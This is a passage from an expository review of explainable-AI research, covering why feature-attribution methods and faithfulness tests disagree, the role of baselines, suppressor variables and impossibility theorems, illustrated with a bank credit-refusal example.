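Krishna and colleagues followed their measurements with an online study of how people resolve these conflicts. The paper gives the number of participants as 24 in one place and 25 in another, about half from universities and half from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions about COMPAS defendants and said how much the explanations in each pair agreed and which one they would rely on. In 68% of the responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed, even though, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers had picked, for each pair of methods, the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best.

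When participants saw a conflict between explanations, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, but gradients times input only 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently its paper was published, 32% were that one explanation better matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. Matching intuition shows only that an explanation is plausible, and a method's publication date is no evidence about a particular explanation.

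The paper's headline figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule or no way of resolving a conflict. The question was about participants' own work, and only the 14 people who had met such conflicts there answered it. Seven had a personal rule, such as using the method with the best-documented software, five had no solution, and two said they would measure faithfulness. The 86% therefore represents 12 people, too few for a reliable percentage, though the direction of the result is clear.

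These answers fit the suspicion that fragmentation can lead people to use the same few methods, which looks like lock-in. People who cannot tell which of two conflicting explanations is right often use the method they already know.

### Why the methods differ

Two members of the same team soon offered an explanation. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all do the same kind of thing. Each replaces the model f near the input x₀ with a simple model g, chosen to minimise the average error over a set of altered inputs:

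g* = argmin E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ].

Here ξ is a random alteration, and its distribution defines the neighbourhood of x₀. The loss ℓ measures how far g is from the model, comparing their scores in some methods and their slopes in others. In all eight methods, g is linear and its weights are the explanation. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

The example of the bank whose model treats all debts above £20,000 alike shows how much that matters. Suppose the model's approval score falls by 0.01 for each £1,000 of debt up to £20,000, and the applicant owes £40,000. Suppose also that debt does not interact with any other feature and that a debt of zero stands for "missing".

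| Method | Neighbourhood | What g must match | Result for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Tiny changes to her real debt | Slope | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Random changes, here with a standard deviation of £10,000 | Slope | −0.0002 per £1,000 |
| Integrated gradients | Her application scaled down by every fraction between 0 and 1 | Slope | −0.2 |
| KernelSHAP | Copies with various sets of features removed | Score | −0.2 |

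Every row is correct. The plain gradient is still zero, and SmoothGrad gives almost zero because only about 2% of its noisy copies fall below £20,000, where the slope is not zero. The last two methods compare her with someone who has no debt, and relative to that person her debt lowers the model's output by 0.2.

The same account applies to the credit notice. Occlusion and KernelSHAP both match scores, but occlusion removes only one factor at a time, while KernelSHAP removes every possible set of factors.

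Methods can disagree even when the model is linear and there is nothing to approximate. Suppose the score is 0.010 × income − 0.009 × debt, both in thousands of pounds, and the applicant earns £30,000 and owes £40,000. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad return the weights, 0.010 and −0.009, and so rank income first. The other methods multiply each weight by the applicant's value, giving 0.30 and −0.36, and so rank debt first. Han and colleagues confirmed this split with a linear model of life expectancy in different countries. It also fits the earlier measurements on tabular data, where plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed well with gradients times input, but the two groups disagreed with each other.

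Han and colleagues then proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the largest error of the simple model g that is chosen to make that error as small as possible. Then for any explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d. By the definition of d, every simple model has an error of at least d at some input, so one need only choose a neighbourhood that contains that input. The theorem is trivial if the model being explained is itself linear, because d is then zero. For other models, one must specify a neighbourhood before one can say which explanation is best.

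Their advice on choosing a method starts from the case where d is zero. If the model is linear, they argue, a good method should recover it exactly. On continuous data this favours plain gradients and SmoothGrad and rules out LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients unless someone modifies their loss functions. That is nearly the opposite of what participants in the online study believed about tabular data. The principle also favours explaining the effect of one more pound of debt, whereas the refused applicant may want to know how much her debts counted against her in total. The natural answer to that question is the weight times the value. Even among the methods that pass, the user still has to choose the neighbourhood. That choice also affects which method scores best in a test, which is one reason tests conflict.

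The theory also does not cover Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++, so it cannot explain the chest X-ray results.

### Are these really contradictions?

If every row of the debt table is correct, the methods may not contradict one another at all. Sarpong and Commey (2026) take this view in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, arguing that many reported conflicts are between methods that compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". They propose that before reporting a substantive disagreement, an analyst should confirm that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, treat missing features the same way, and use the same baseline. The analyst should also measure how much of the difference is approximation error.

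This is true of much of the evidence. Plain gradients and integrated gradients measure different things about debt, so a low correlation between them is no more alarming than one between a car's speed and the distance it has travelled. It does not prove that either method is broken.

But the credit notice passes every step of the check, and the two methods still select different reasons. Both explain the same score in terms of the same four factors, remove a factor in the same way, use the same baseline and involve no approximation. One measures each factor's share of the total, and the other measures the effect of removing that factor alone. These answer different questions, but the applicant asked only why the bank refused her, and the law entitles her to one list of principal reasons. Someone has to decide which quantity "principal reasons" refers to, because the answer can't be derived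 from the mathematics of the methods.

Knowing which question a method answers may not be enough to learn from its explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a user learns about a model from an explanation, beyond the prediction itself. If she can assume little or nothing about the model, she learns nothing new from common methods. They become informative once she can assume that the model is simple or that its outputs do not change abruptly. For instance, she cannot infer from a gradient of zero at £40,000 of debt what would happen at £15,000 unless she already knows something about the shape of the curve.

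Repeated runs of a single method can also disagree, even on the same input. SHAP estimates usually depend on a random sample of background data, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compares repeated runs on the same input. For some neural networks, the scores barely changed between runs, but the set of top three features was unstable. When several features have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change which ones make the list of top features, and most of the interviewed data scientists relied on that list.

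In a related experiment, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the prediction model fixed and replaced exact values of one continuous feature with a small number of bands, as a bank might do with age. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, yet in up to 94% the SHAP scores changed substantially while the class stayed the same. Mostly the size of the scores changed, rather than which feature ranked first. With five or more bands, LIME's scores changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data. This doesn't show that LIME is more stable, because its random variation may have hidden the effect. The difference may also come from how LIME works, since it still altered the exact values rather than the bands. The experiment could not separate these possibilities.

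Explanations can also differ between models when the explanation method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different types of model that make the same predictions and finds that their attributions differ. Two models can reach the same decisions by different routes, so this need not be a fault in SHAP. But an applicant's "principal reasons" could change when the bank replaces its model, even if the new one would have refused the same people.

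### Training a model until its explanations agree

Some researchers have tried to remove the disagreement by changing the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a second goal to the training of neural networks. Besides predicting well, the network had to produce similar explanations under plain gradients and integrated gradients. The training procedure minimises

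(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement,

where the disagreement term combines the correlation between the two sets of scores with the correlation between their rankings. A higher λ gives more agreement and usually less accuracy.

With λ set to 0.5, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on California housing data. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected from random rankings, to 79%. On a dataset of electricity prices, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and on all three datasets the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

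The network may have learned to produce explanations that agree but are worthless. No true attributions were available to check the explanations against, so Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data and counted how often at least one appeared among an explanation's top five features. With consensus training, the share of LIME explanations that included a random column in the top five fell from 11.8% to 9.1% on the electricity data. The share for SmoothGrad fell from 43.1% to less than 1% on the bank marketing data. Consensus training therefore did not make the methods more likely to select useless features, and sometimes made them less likely to do so. The test cannot show whether the methods rank the real features correctly.

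Part of the effect seems to come from making the network behave more like a linear model, for which the choice of neighbourhood matters less. Linearity doesn't explain all of it, because an ordinary technique that also made the networks more linear barely increased agreement. The approach also produces a different model. That may suit a bank that is about to train one, but an auditor who has to explain a refusal from last year still has to work with the old model and its conflicting explanations.

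Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that consensus does not make a model inherently more interpretable, but they see it as a sanity check. *XALIGN* (2026), which introduces a tool for comparing explanations visually, similarly treats agreement across methods as a practical sign of robustness and disagreement as a reason to investigate. This is sensible up to a point, because if methods with quite different neighbourhoods all rank debt first, the analyst's conclusion does not depend on which of them she ran.

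Agreement between explanation methods is stronger evidence when the methods are more independent. Two of the three attribution methods compared in *XALIGN* compute Shapley values, so a match between those two is weak evidence. LIME and SHAP are also vulnerable to the same attack, which Slack and colleagues used to hide discrimination. An auditor who ran both on a system disguised this way might get the same innocent explanation from each for a refusal that was actually based on the applicant's race.

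## Why do tests of faithfulness contradict one another?

Two methods can give the same explanation and both be wrong, so researchers also test explanations against the model itself. The ideal test of faithfulness would compare an explanation with the true one, which is unknown for most models. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call this problem the "Challenge of Unverifiability". Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input or the model and checking whether the output, or the explanation, changes as it should. The many tests of this kind often rank the same explanations in different orders.

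### How the tests work

Most tests compare the applicant's real file, x, with altered copies of it. Let s be the model's score for the output being explained, here the refusal. A test usually "removes" a feature by replacing it with a baseline value, such as the average for all applicants.

*Infidelity* treats an explanation as a forecast. The program subtracts a random change I from the input. The explanation φ, a list of feature scores, implies that s will fall by φ·I, which is each feature's score times the change in that feature, added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of this forecast, so lower is better:

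infidelity = E[ (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ].

*Sufficiency* and *comprehensiveness* use only the set R of features that the explanation ranks highest:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept),

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed).

If the model relied on the features in R, keeping only those features should preserve most of the score, and removing them should eliminate most of it. A good explanation therefore has a low value for sufficiency and a high value for comprehensiveness.

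*Deletion* and *insertion* curves extend the same idea to sets of every size. In the deletion test, also known as pixel flipping, the program sets pixels to zero in order of importance and records s after each step. A good explanation makes s fall sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. *Faithfulness correlation* removes many random sets of features instead of following the order of importance, and correlates the fall in s with the sum of the removed features' scores in the explanation.

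*ROAR* (remove and retrain) also changes the model. The experimenter removes the top-ranked features from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy drops. A large drop suggests that the explanation method found informative features. ROAR evaluates a method across a whole dataset, whereas the other tests can score a single explanation.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two randomisation checks. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and compares the explanations before and after. The second compares explanations of a normally trained model with those of a model trained on shuffled labels. If the explanations stay much the same, they cannot depend closely on what the model has learned.

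An explanation that changes when the model's weights are randomised is not necessarily faithful. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) included maps of random noise, which did well on the weight-randomisation check because the noise was different each time. The check can therefore, at most, rule a method out. Hedström and colleagues also list several later papers that found confounding factors in it.

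### Three tests, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a small example in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict even though every number is exact. A model has four features, A, B, C and D, and its score is 20 when all four are present. Removing some of them gives these scores:

| Features left | Score |
|---|---|
| B, C, D | 8 |
| A, C, D | 17 |
| A, B, D | 18 |
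| A, B, C | 19 |
| B, C | 7 |
| C, D | 6 |
| A, D | 5 |
| A, B | 1 |

Three possible explanations give different scores to features A, B, C and D. The first scores them 12, 3, 2 and 1, so its top two features are A and B. The second scores them 2, 4, 3 and 1, so its top two are B and C. The third scores them 2, 1, 4 and 3, so its top two are C and D. In this example, the infidelity test removes one feature at a time, while the other two tests keep or remove the top two.

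Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, and removing B, C or D alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. The explanation (12, 3, 2, 1) matches these drops exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The explanation (2, 4, 3, 1) is off by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 25.5. B and C do best on sufficiency because keeping only those two leaves a score of 7, a loss of just 13. C and D do best on comprehensiveness because removing both leaves a score of 1, a loss of 19.

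| Explanation | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | A, B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | B, C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | C, D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one test, and the one with perfect infidelity scores worst on the other two. This happens because the features interact. C and D are substitutes, so removing either lowers the score by only 1 or 2 points, while removing both lowers it by 19. A depends on the other features. Removing it lowers the score by 12, but A and B on their own score only 1.

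The perfect infidelity score also depends on removing features one at a time. The explanation (12, 3, 2, 1) implies that removing C and D together would lower the model's output by 3 points, but it actually lowers it by 19. A version of infidelity that removed features in pairs would penalise this error.

Tests can also differ in how they treat evidence against an output. Suppose the applicant has been in the same job for many years, which counts in her favour. If an explanation of her refusal ranks this feature among the most important, its comprehensiveness score would fall, because removing the feature would raise the support for refusal. Its score on the *prediction gap on important features* would improve, because that test measures the size of the change in either direction. Comprehensiveness suits an explanation that claims to list reasons for the refusal, while the prediction gap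 suits one that claims to list whatever affected it.

### How often real tests conflict

Researchers have known for some time that tests of faithfulness also contradict one another outside invented examples. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability checks from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to tests of saliency maps. According to Shanklin and colleagues' summary of the result, these tests do not measure the same notion of fidelity.

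Hedström and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, and explained its outputs with plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. Of the three methods, plain gradients ranked first on one test of faithfulness and last on another.

Stassin and colleagues compared 14 tests in a larger study, six of them for faithfulness. They applied the tests to nine explanation methods and three worthless maps, using 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 smaller images from CIFAR-10. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. No two faithfulness tests correlated significantly on every network and dataset. The closest pair on ImageNet was faithfulness correlation and a similar test, *faithfulness estimate*, which ordered roughly nine pairs in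 ten the same way (τ was 0.82 on one network and 0.73 on another). This agreement did not hold on CIFAR-10.

The largest of these comparisons is LATEC, a benchmark that Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) presented in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It covers 17 methods and 20 tests, 11 of them for faithfulness, on photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes. With several models and datasets for each kind of data, the benchmark includes 7,560 combinations.

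On images, occlusion ranked second of the 17 methods on faithfulness correlation but sixteenth on pixel flipping. A method based on attention, the mechanism a transformer network uses to relate parts of its input to one another, ranked first on three faithfulness tests and last on sufficiency. A researcher who wanted to promote either method could pick a test that favoured it.

The tests partly agreed. LIME never ranked higher than ninth on any of the 11, so they give fairly consistent grounds for avoiding it on images. Klein and colleagues also checked whether each method's ranks on different tests varied significantly less than random ranks would. They usually did for SHAP-based methods, but for occlusion and three other methods they did in only about 27% of cases, compared with roughly 10% expected by chance. These figures cover tests of robustness and complexity as well as faithfulness,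 and a check based on so few ranks can easily miss moderate agreement.

Klein and colleagues recommend using many tests, averaging each method's ranks and reporting how much the ranks vary. This makes it harder to pick a test that favors a particular method, but the average is difficult to interpret. Occlusion, for example, has an average rank of about 9 on images, but some tests place it near the top and others near the bottom. The average also depends on which tests happen to exist, since several tests closely related to pixel flipping are counted separately.

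### The choice of baseline

A test can give opposite results if the experimenter changes only the baseline. For example, the bank model treats all debts above £20,000 alike, and one applicant owes £40,000. If a comprehensiveness test replaces her debt with zero, the support for refusal falls by 0.2, and an explanation that names debt does well. If the test replaces it with an average debt of £25,000, the support doesn't change, and the same explanation scores zero.

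Neither baseline is a mistake, because each compares her with a different person, so choosing a baseline is part of choosing the question. For images, however, the choice is often arbitrary. Replacing pixels with black is common, but it removes very little from a photograph of a black cat. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the population average, random training examples and blurred images among the usual options.

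Stassin and colleagues measured the effect by running each faithfulness test on ImageNet with four baselines: black, white and two kinds of random value. One test, *selectivity*, which removes whole patches of an image instead of single pixels, gave similar rankings with all four (τ was always above 0.85). The other tests were much less stable. For pixel flipping, some pairs of baselines gave rankings with τ below 0.2, which means that fewer than 60% of ranked pairs stayed in the same order when only the replacement colour changed.

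The baseline also affects how far different tests agree. A test of *monotonicity* adds features in order of importance and checks that the score keeps rising. Its correlation with pixel flipping was −0.67 with white pixels and −0.01 with one of the random baselines. Stassin and colleagues recommend reporting faithfulness results for several baselines. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a new method is better or just suits the baseline its inventors chose.

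### Altered inputs unlike anything in the training data

Removing features often produces an input unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a photograph with hundreds of black specks. If the score then falls, the test cannot show whether the model lost evidence it relied on or is just reacting unpredictably to a strange image. Slack and colleagues exploited the same weakness when they built systems that behaved well only on artificial-looking inputs.

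This may be why worthless explanations sometimes do well. Stassin and colleagues tested random noise, a fixed blob in the centre of the image, and the output of a Sobel filter, which highlights edges without using the model. A faithfulness test should rank all three near the bottom, but none did so on every network and dataset. The random noise ranked well on pixel flipping and selectivity with one type of network, and the central blob ranked best or worst on the monotonicity test depending on the dataset.

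Random maps scatter the deleted pixels across the whole picture, which probably disrupts the network more than blanking out one compact region. Stassin and colleagues also noticed that gradient methods, whose maps are speckled too, usually beat other methods on such tests. If scattered deletions are more disruptive, pixel flipping partly measures how finely scattered an explanation's important pixels are. Stassin and colleagues suggest comparing only methods with similar-looking maps.

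The edge filter did best, and very well, on a test that measures how little an explanation changes between similar inputs. This test does not measure faithfulness, but a researcher who relied on it would rank the edge filter above methods that at least use the model.

ROAR addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on the altered examples, so any loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. But the new model can learn to do without the missing features. Suppose the bank's model relies heavily on income and ignores postcodes. After ROAR removes income, the new model can use postcodes instead and remain almost as accurate. The small loss would count against an explanation that correctly said the original model relied on income. ROAR is therefore better at showing which features carry information that no other feature supplies than at showing which features the bank's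 model used.

This may also explain why some of its results do not carry over to other tests. Klein and colleagues report that Hooker and colleagues, who devised ROAR, found general improvements from SmoothGrad and a related technique. In their own benchmark, which did not retrain any models, Klein and colleagues found no substantial gain in faithfulness from either.

### Noise

Some tests give unstable results even when nothing important has changed. Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, a framework for detecting this. They made changes to the input or to the network's weights that were too small to alter the prediction, after which a good test should still rank the explanation methods in the same order. They also made changes large enough to alter the prediction, which should lower the scores a good test gives. They combined the results into a single number, where 1 is ideal.

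On ImageNet, pixel flipping scored 0.698 and faithfulness correlation 0.480. Under faithfulness correlation, methods kept their rank after small changes in 34% of cases when the team altered one of the two (input or weights) and in 33% when it altered the other. The comparison included only three methods, so shuffling them at random would have given 33%. After large changes, the score fell in 47% and 55% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. Pixel flipping did better on both measures. Its methods kept their rank in about 71% of cases after small changes, and its score fell in 57% and 86% of cases after large ones.

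A high score in MetaQuantus shows that a test is reliable, but not that it measures faithfulness. A test that always favoured explanations with many scattered pixels might still score highly. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check whether a test measures the intended quality without true explanations for comparison.

Three years later, faithfulness correlation did no better on newer networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explanation methods to 1,000 photographs, using one older convolutional network and seven vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The average faithfulness correlation for a method on a network ranged only from −0.072 to +0.085. Eleven of the methods work on all eight networks, and a statistical test found no evidence that any of these was consistently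 better than the others (p = 0.57).

The settings explain much of this. To save computing time, the researchers calculated each image's correlation from only 20 random removals instead of the software's default of 100. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the scores for single images varied by almost exactly that much. Each removal also changed only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, so it had little measurable effect. Finally, the researchers took the absolute value of every feature score beforehand, which makes evidence against a prediction look like evidence for it. The result casts doubt on common settings more than on the idea behind the test, and Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the configuration they used.

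Nishankar and colleagues' other faithfulness test, faithfulness estimate, separated the methods better but inconsistently. Grad-CAM scored +0.229 on the convolutional network and −0.093 on one of the transformers. Taken literally, the second score means that the pixels Grad-CAM marked as important tended to affect that network's output less than the rest did. The differences between methods narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. They had only eight networks to compare, so they treat this result as inconclusive.

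### Does fixing the removal procedure help?

If much of the conflict comes from baselines and strange inputs, a better way to remove features should reduce it. Blücher and colleagues (2024) argued that fixing the removal procedure restores part of the agreement. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It tested 13 explanation methods on four models that read forms, receipts and other documents, using eight datasets and 17 tests, nine of them for faithfulness.

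They began by choosing a baseline for each kind of information in a document, such as its words, their positions or the page image. They tested several possible replacement values by replacing between 10% and 80% of the features at random and measuring how much the model's performance fell. They then chose the replacement that reduced performance least. They reasoned that every baseline removes the information, so any extra damage probably comes from the strangeness of the altered input. For page images this favoured the average image over random pixels, and for words it favoured the placeholder for a hidden word. The reasoning is plausible, but a replacement might also do less damage because it leaves some of the information in place.

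With these baselines, five of the nine faithfulness tests, including sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and a version of the deletion curve, agreed strongly on how to rank the methods. A sixth correlated moderately with them, at about 0.5 to 0.65. A seventh correlated only weakly with one of the five, and the last two, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with any other test.

Faithfulness correlation did far better in Saifullah and colleagues' study than in the study of vision transformers. They grouped features into whole words and image patches and removed 20%, 40% or 60% of them at a time. The rankings were nearly the same at all three levels. Removing enough of the input to have a measurable effect probably helps a lot.

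The two tests that agreed with none of the others have obvious defects. The monotonicity test gives only a pass or a fail, and almost every explanation failed because even the slightest dip in the curve counts as a failure. Infidelity gave nearly identical scores to all the methods except the two based on attention. It added random noise to the input, while the other tests used the chosen baselines. The infidelity test in the four-feature example removed whole features, so it is a rather different test even though it has the same name and formula.

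Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a related weakness in the noise version on tabular data. They damaged explanations by shuffling which effect belonged to which value of a feature, so that an explanation might credit a low income with the effect of a high one. Infidelity missed the damage. Their own test, which adds up the effects in an explanation to predict the model's outputs on new cases, detected it. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, intact SHAP explanations scored 0.80 and shuffled ones −0.42. The damage they chose suits their test, which treats an explanation as a set of curves, but an infidelity test that misses it is hard to trust.

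Saifullah and colleagues did not rerun the five tests with mismatched baselines, so shared baselines may not be why the tests agreed. Stassin and colleagues had used one baseline, black pixels, for all their main results and found no pair of faithfulness tests that agreed everywhere, so a shared baseline is not enough on its own to produce agreement. The less disruptive baselines and the larger features in the document study may have mattered more.

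Some of the agreement may also be circular. Saifullah and colleagues used the same baselines to produce and test the explanations, and occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall. Like occlusion, most of these tests remove features and measure how much the output changes. Occlusion may rank highest partly because the tests share its definition of importance.

Even a perfect removal procedure would not resolve the conflict in the four-feature example, where the tests share one baseline and involve no sampling. Someone who can change only one feature should care most about A, because removing it lowers the score more than removing any other single feature. An auditor who wants to know whether the output would stay the same without the stated reasons should prefer the explanation that names C and D, because removing both reduces the score to almost nothing.

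## Could there be one correct standard for explanations?

Tests of faithfulness may conflict because nobody has found the right one yet, or because no single right one exists. Some researchers want to define correctness formally, with a separate definition for each purpose. Others have proved that the axioms behind popular methods do not guarantee useful answers. Still others think the word "faithful" can be read in more than one way, so several tests can be legitimate, and which ones apply depends on the setting.

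### A definition of correctness for each purpose

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, blame the way researchers develop explanation methods. Researchers design an algorithm without first defining importance, so whatever it highlights counts as important. One of their examples has a target Y and two features, where X₁ = Y − X₂ and X₂ is statistically independent of Y.

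Suppose Y is the level of some substance in a patient's blood. A faulty machine reads it too low by an amount X₂, which varies from day to day and has nothing to do with the patient. The model receives the machine's reading, X₁, and the day's error, X₂, recorded in a calibration log. X₂ alone is useless for predicting Y, but X₁ + X₂ = Y, so the best linear model gives each a weight of 1. X₂ is a *suppressor variable*, a feature that is not associated with the target but that a model can use to remove noise from one that is.

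If the true level is 5 and the machine reads 3 too low, the model adds a reading of 2 and an error of 3. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign 2 to the reading and 3 to the error, so the top-ranked feature contains no information about the patient. Plain gradients assign 1 to each feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the formulas for a similar two-feature problem and shows that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all involve the suppressor.

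Removal tests do not expose the problem. Replacing X₂ with zero changes the output from 5 to 2, which makes the prediction worse, so an explanation that names X₂ scores better. Readable models have the same problem, since anyone can see this model's weights and still misunderstand them. Haufe and colleagues extend the point to additive models, the main alternative to SHAP on tabular data.

As a minimum requirement, they propose the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important has a statistical association with the target:

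feature j gets a nonzero score ⇒ Xⱼ is not independent of Y.

A few methods meet the requirement in simple cases. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the blood example the output equals Y, so the machine's error gets a score of zero. Pattern can do this because it uses both the model and the correlations in the data.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes how a suppressor could mislead a doctor. The normal level of a disease marker may differ between men and women even if the disease is equally common in both. An accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the patient's result. A doctor who learns that sex was "important" to the model may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

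The score may still describe the model truthfully. If a clerk types 4 instead of 3 into the calibration log, the model's output rises by 1, and someone looking for data-entry errors needs to know that. But if the machine's error grows by 1, the reading falls by 1, the logged error rises by 1, and the output stays the same. So the question of whether the model "depends on" X₂ has two correct answers. Wilming and colleagues distinguish a feature's influence on the model from its relation to the target. They base their definition on the relation to the target because they think people usually read explanations that way.

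The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute to cancel its effect on some other feature. An auditor enforcing a ban on any use of the attribute would want an explanation to include that weight. But the weight alone could mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the model treats the attribute as a sign of poor work.

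The property also has weaknesses as a standard. A method that listed the features correlated with the target, without using the model, would satisfy it. The property also applies to each feature separately. Suppose the target is 1 exactly when two fair coin flips differ. Each flip is independent of the target, so under the property neither may be given importance, even though together they determine the target. Haufe and colleagues present the property as necessary but not sufficient for the common purposes of XAI. This example suggests that it is not always necessary. Wilming and colleagues left interacting features for later work.

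The broader argument does not depend on this one property. A regulator checking for discrimination, a physician checking for medically irrelevant features and a developer looking for unused inputs ask different questions. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state each question formally before designing a method, then test the method on synthetic data for which they know the right answer.

Stating a question formally can also show that it cannot be answered with the available data. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues on advising people how to change an outcome. Such advice in general requires complete knowledge of how the variables cause one another, which observational data alone cannot supply.

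But Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can readily prove that a formal definition matches what people wanted. They would rely instead on consensus within teams from several disciplines. Their proposal would therefore produce a standard for each purpose only after people had agreed on what that purpose requires.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Researchers could also set a single standard by listing the properties that any good explanation must have and accepting whichever method has them. Much of the appeal of SHAP and integrated gradients comes from this approach. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that two of the most common properties do not guarantee an informative explanation.

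The first is *completeness*, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. The second is *linearity*, which means that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores must be the sums of theirs. The theorem also assumes that the user knows only that the model belongs to a moderately rich class, whose members can bend in many ways. Neural networks are easily rich enough.

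The applicant who owes £40,000 illustrates the result. Suppose debt does not interact with other features, the baseline is no debt, and her explanation gives debt a score of −0.2. At least three models fit that explanation.

| How the approval score changes with debt | Loss at £35,000 | Loss at £40,000 | Effect of repaying £5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls until £20,000, then stays flat | 0.200 | 0.200 | None |
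| Falls in a straight line | 0.175 | 0.200 | Score rises by 0.025 |
| Falls further, then partly recovers | 0.300 | 0.200 | Score falls by 0.100 |

Completeness requires the same score of −0.2 in every row, because the score depends only on the two ends of the curve. SHAP usually compares an applicant with an average over many others, but one can bend the rest of the curve so that this average stays the same too. So the applicant cannot tell from the explanation whether repaying £5,000 would help her, hurt her or do nothing.

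Suppose she uses a rule to decide from the scores whether repayment would help. The rule's *sensitivity* is its chance of answering yes when the truth is yes, and its *specificity* is its chance of answering no when the truth is no. Someone who guesses at random, ignoring the scores and answering yes with probability p, has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in the worst case over the possible models, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can exceed that sum.

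The theorem does not show that SHAP usually fails. The third curve in the table is odd, and a bank could constrain its model so that the approval score never rises as debt rises. The applicant would then know that repaying debt could not lower her score, but not whether it would raise it. If she knew the model was linear, she could divide 0.2 by £40,000 and work out the exact effect of any repayment.

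The theorem does not cover plain gradients because they are not complete, and they can answer questions about very small changes. For a repayment of £5,000, the bank can run the model again with a debt of £35,000. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct check once someone has stated the question. More complicated questions need more runs, but the applicant's question needs only one.

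A later theorem concerns models that a bank might have trained instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that one closely tracks another, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, stable and complete (free of ties). Suppose applicants' incomes and savings rise and fall together. Two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on savings. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and savings first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't rank the two features as tied. The core proof takes four lines, and a proof checker has verified it.

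A bank can reasonably give up any one of the three, depending on what it wants to know. An applicant refused by a particular model needs a ranking that is faithful to that model, even if another training run would have produced a different ranking. An economist studying what predicts default in general might prefer to report income and savings as tied.

### Faithful to which claim?

The theorems suggest that someone has to specify a question before judging an answer. Jacovi and Goldberg reached a similar conclusion by examining the word "faithful". In their first paper on the subject, Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of it. They traced the published tests to three assumptions:

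- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

All three assumptions can fail. Two banks can refuse the same people for different reasons, and features often interact. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers kept using such assumptions to find counterexamples and then declaring a method unfaithful. Every explanation leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg asked instead for degrees of faithfulness, so that a user could call a method faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

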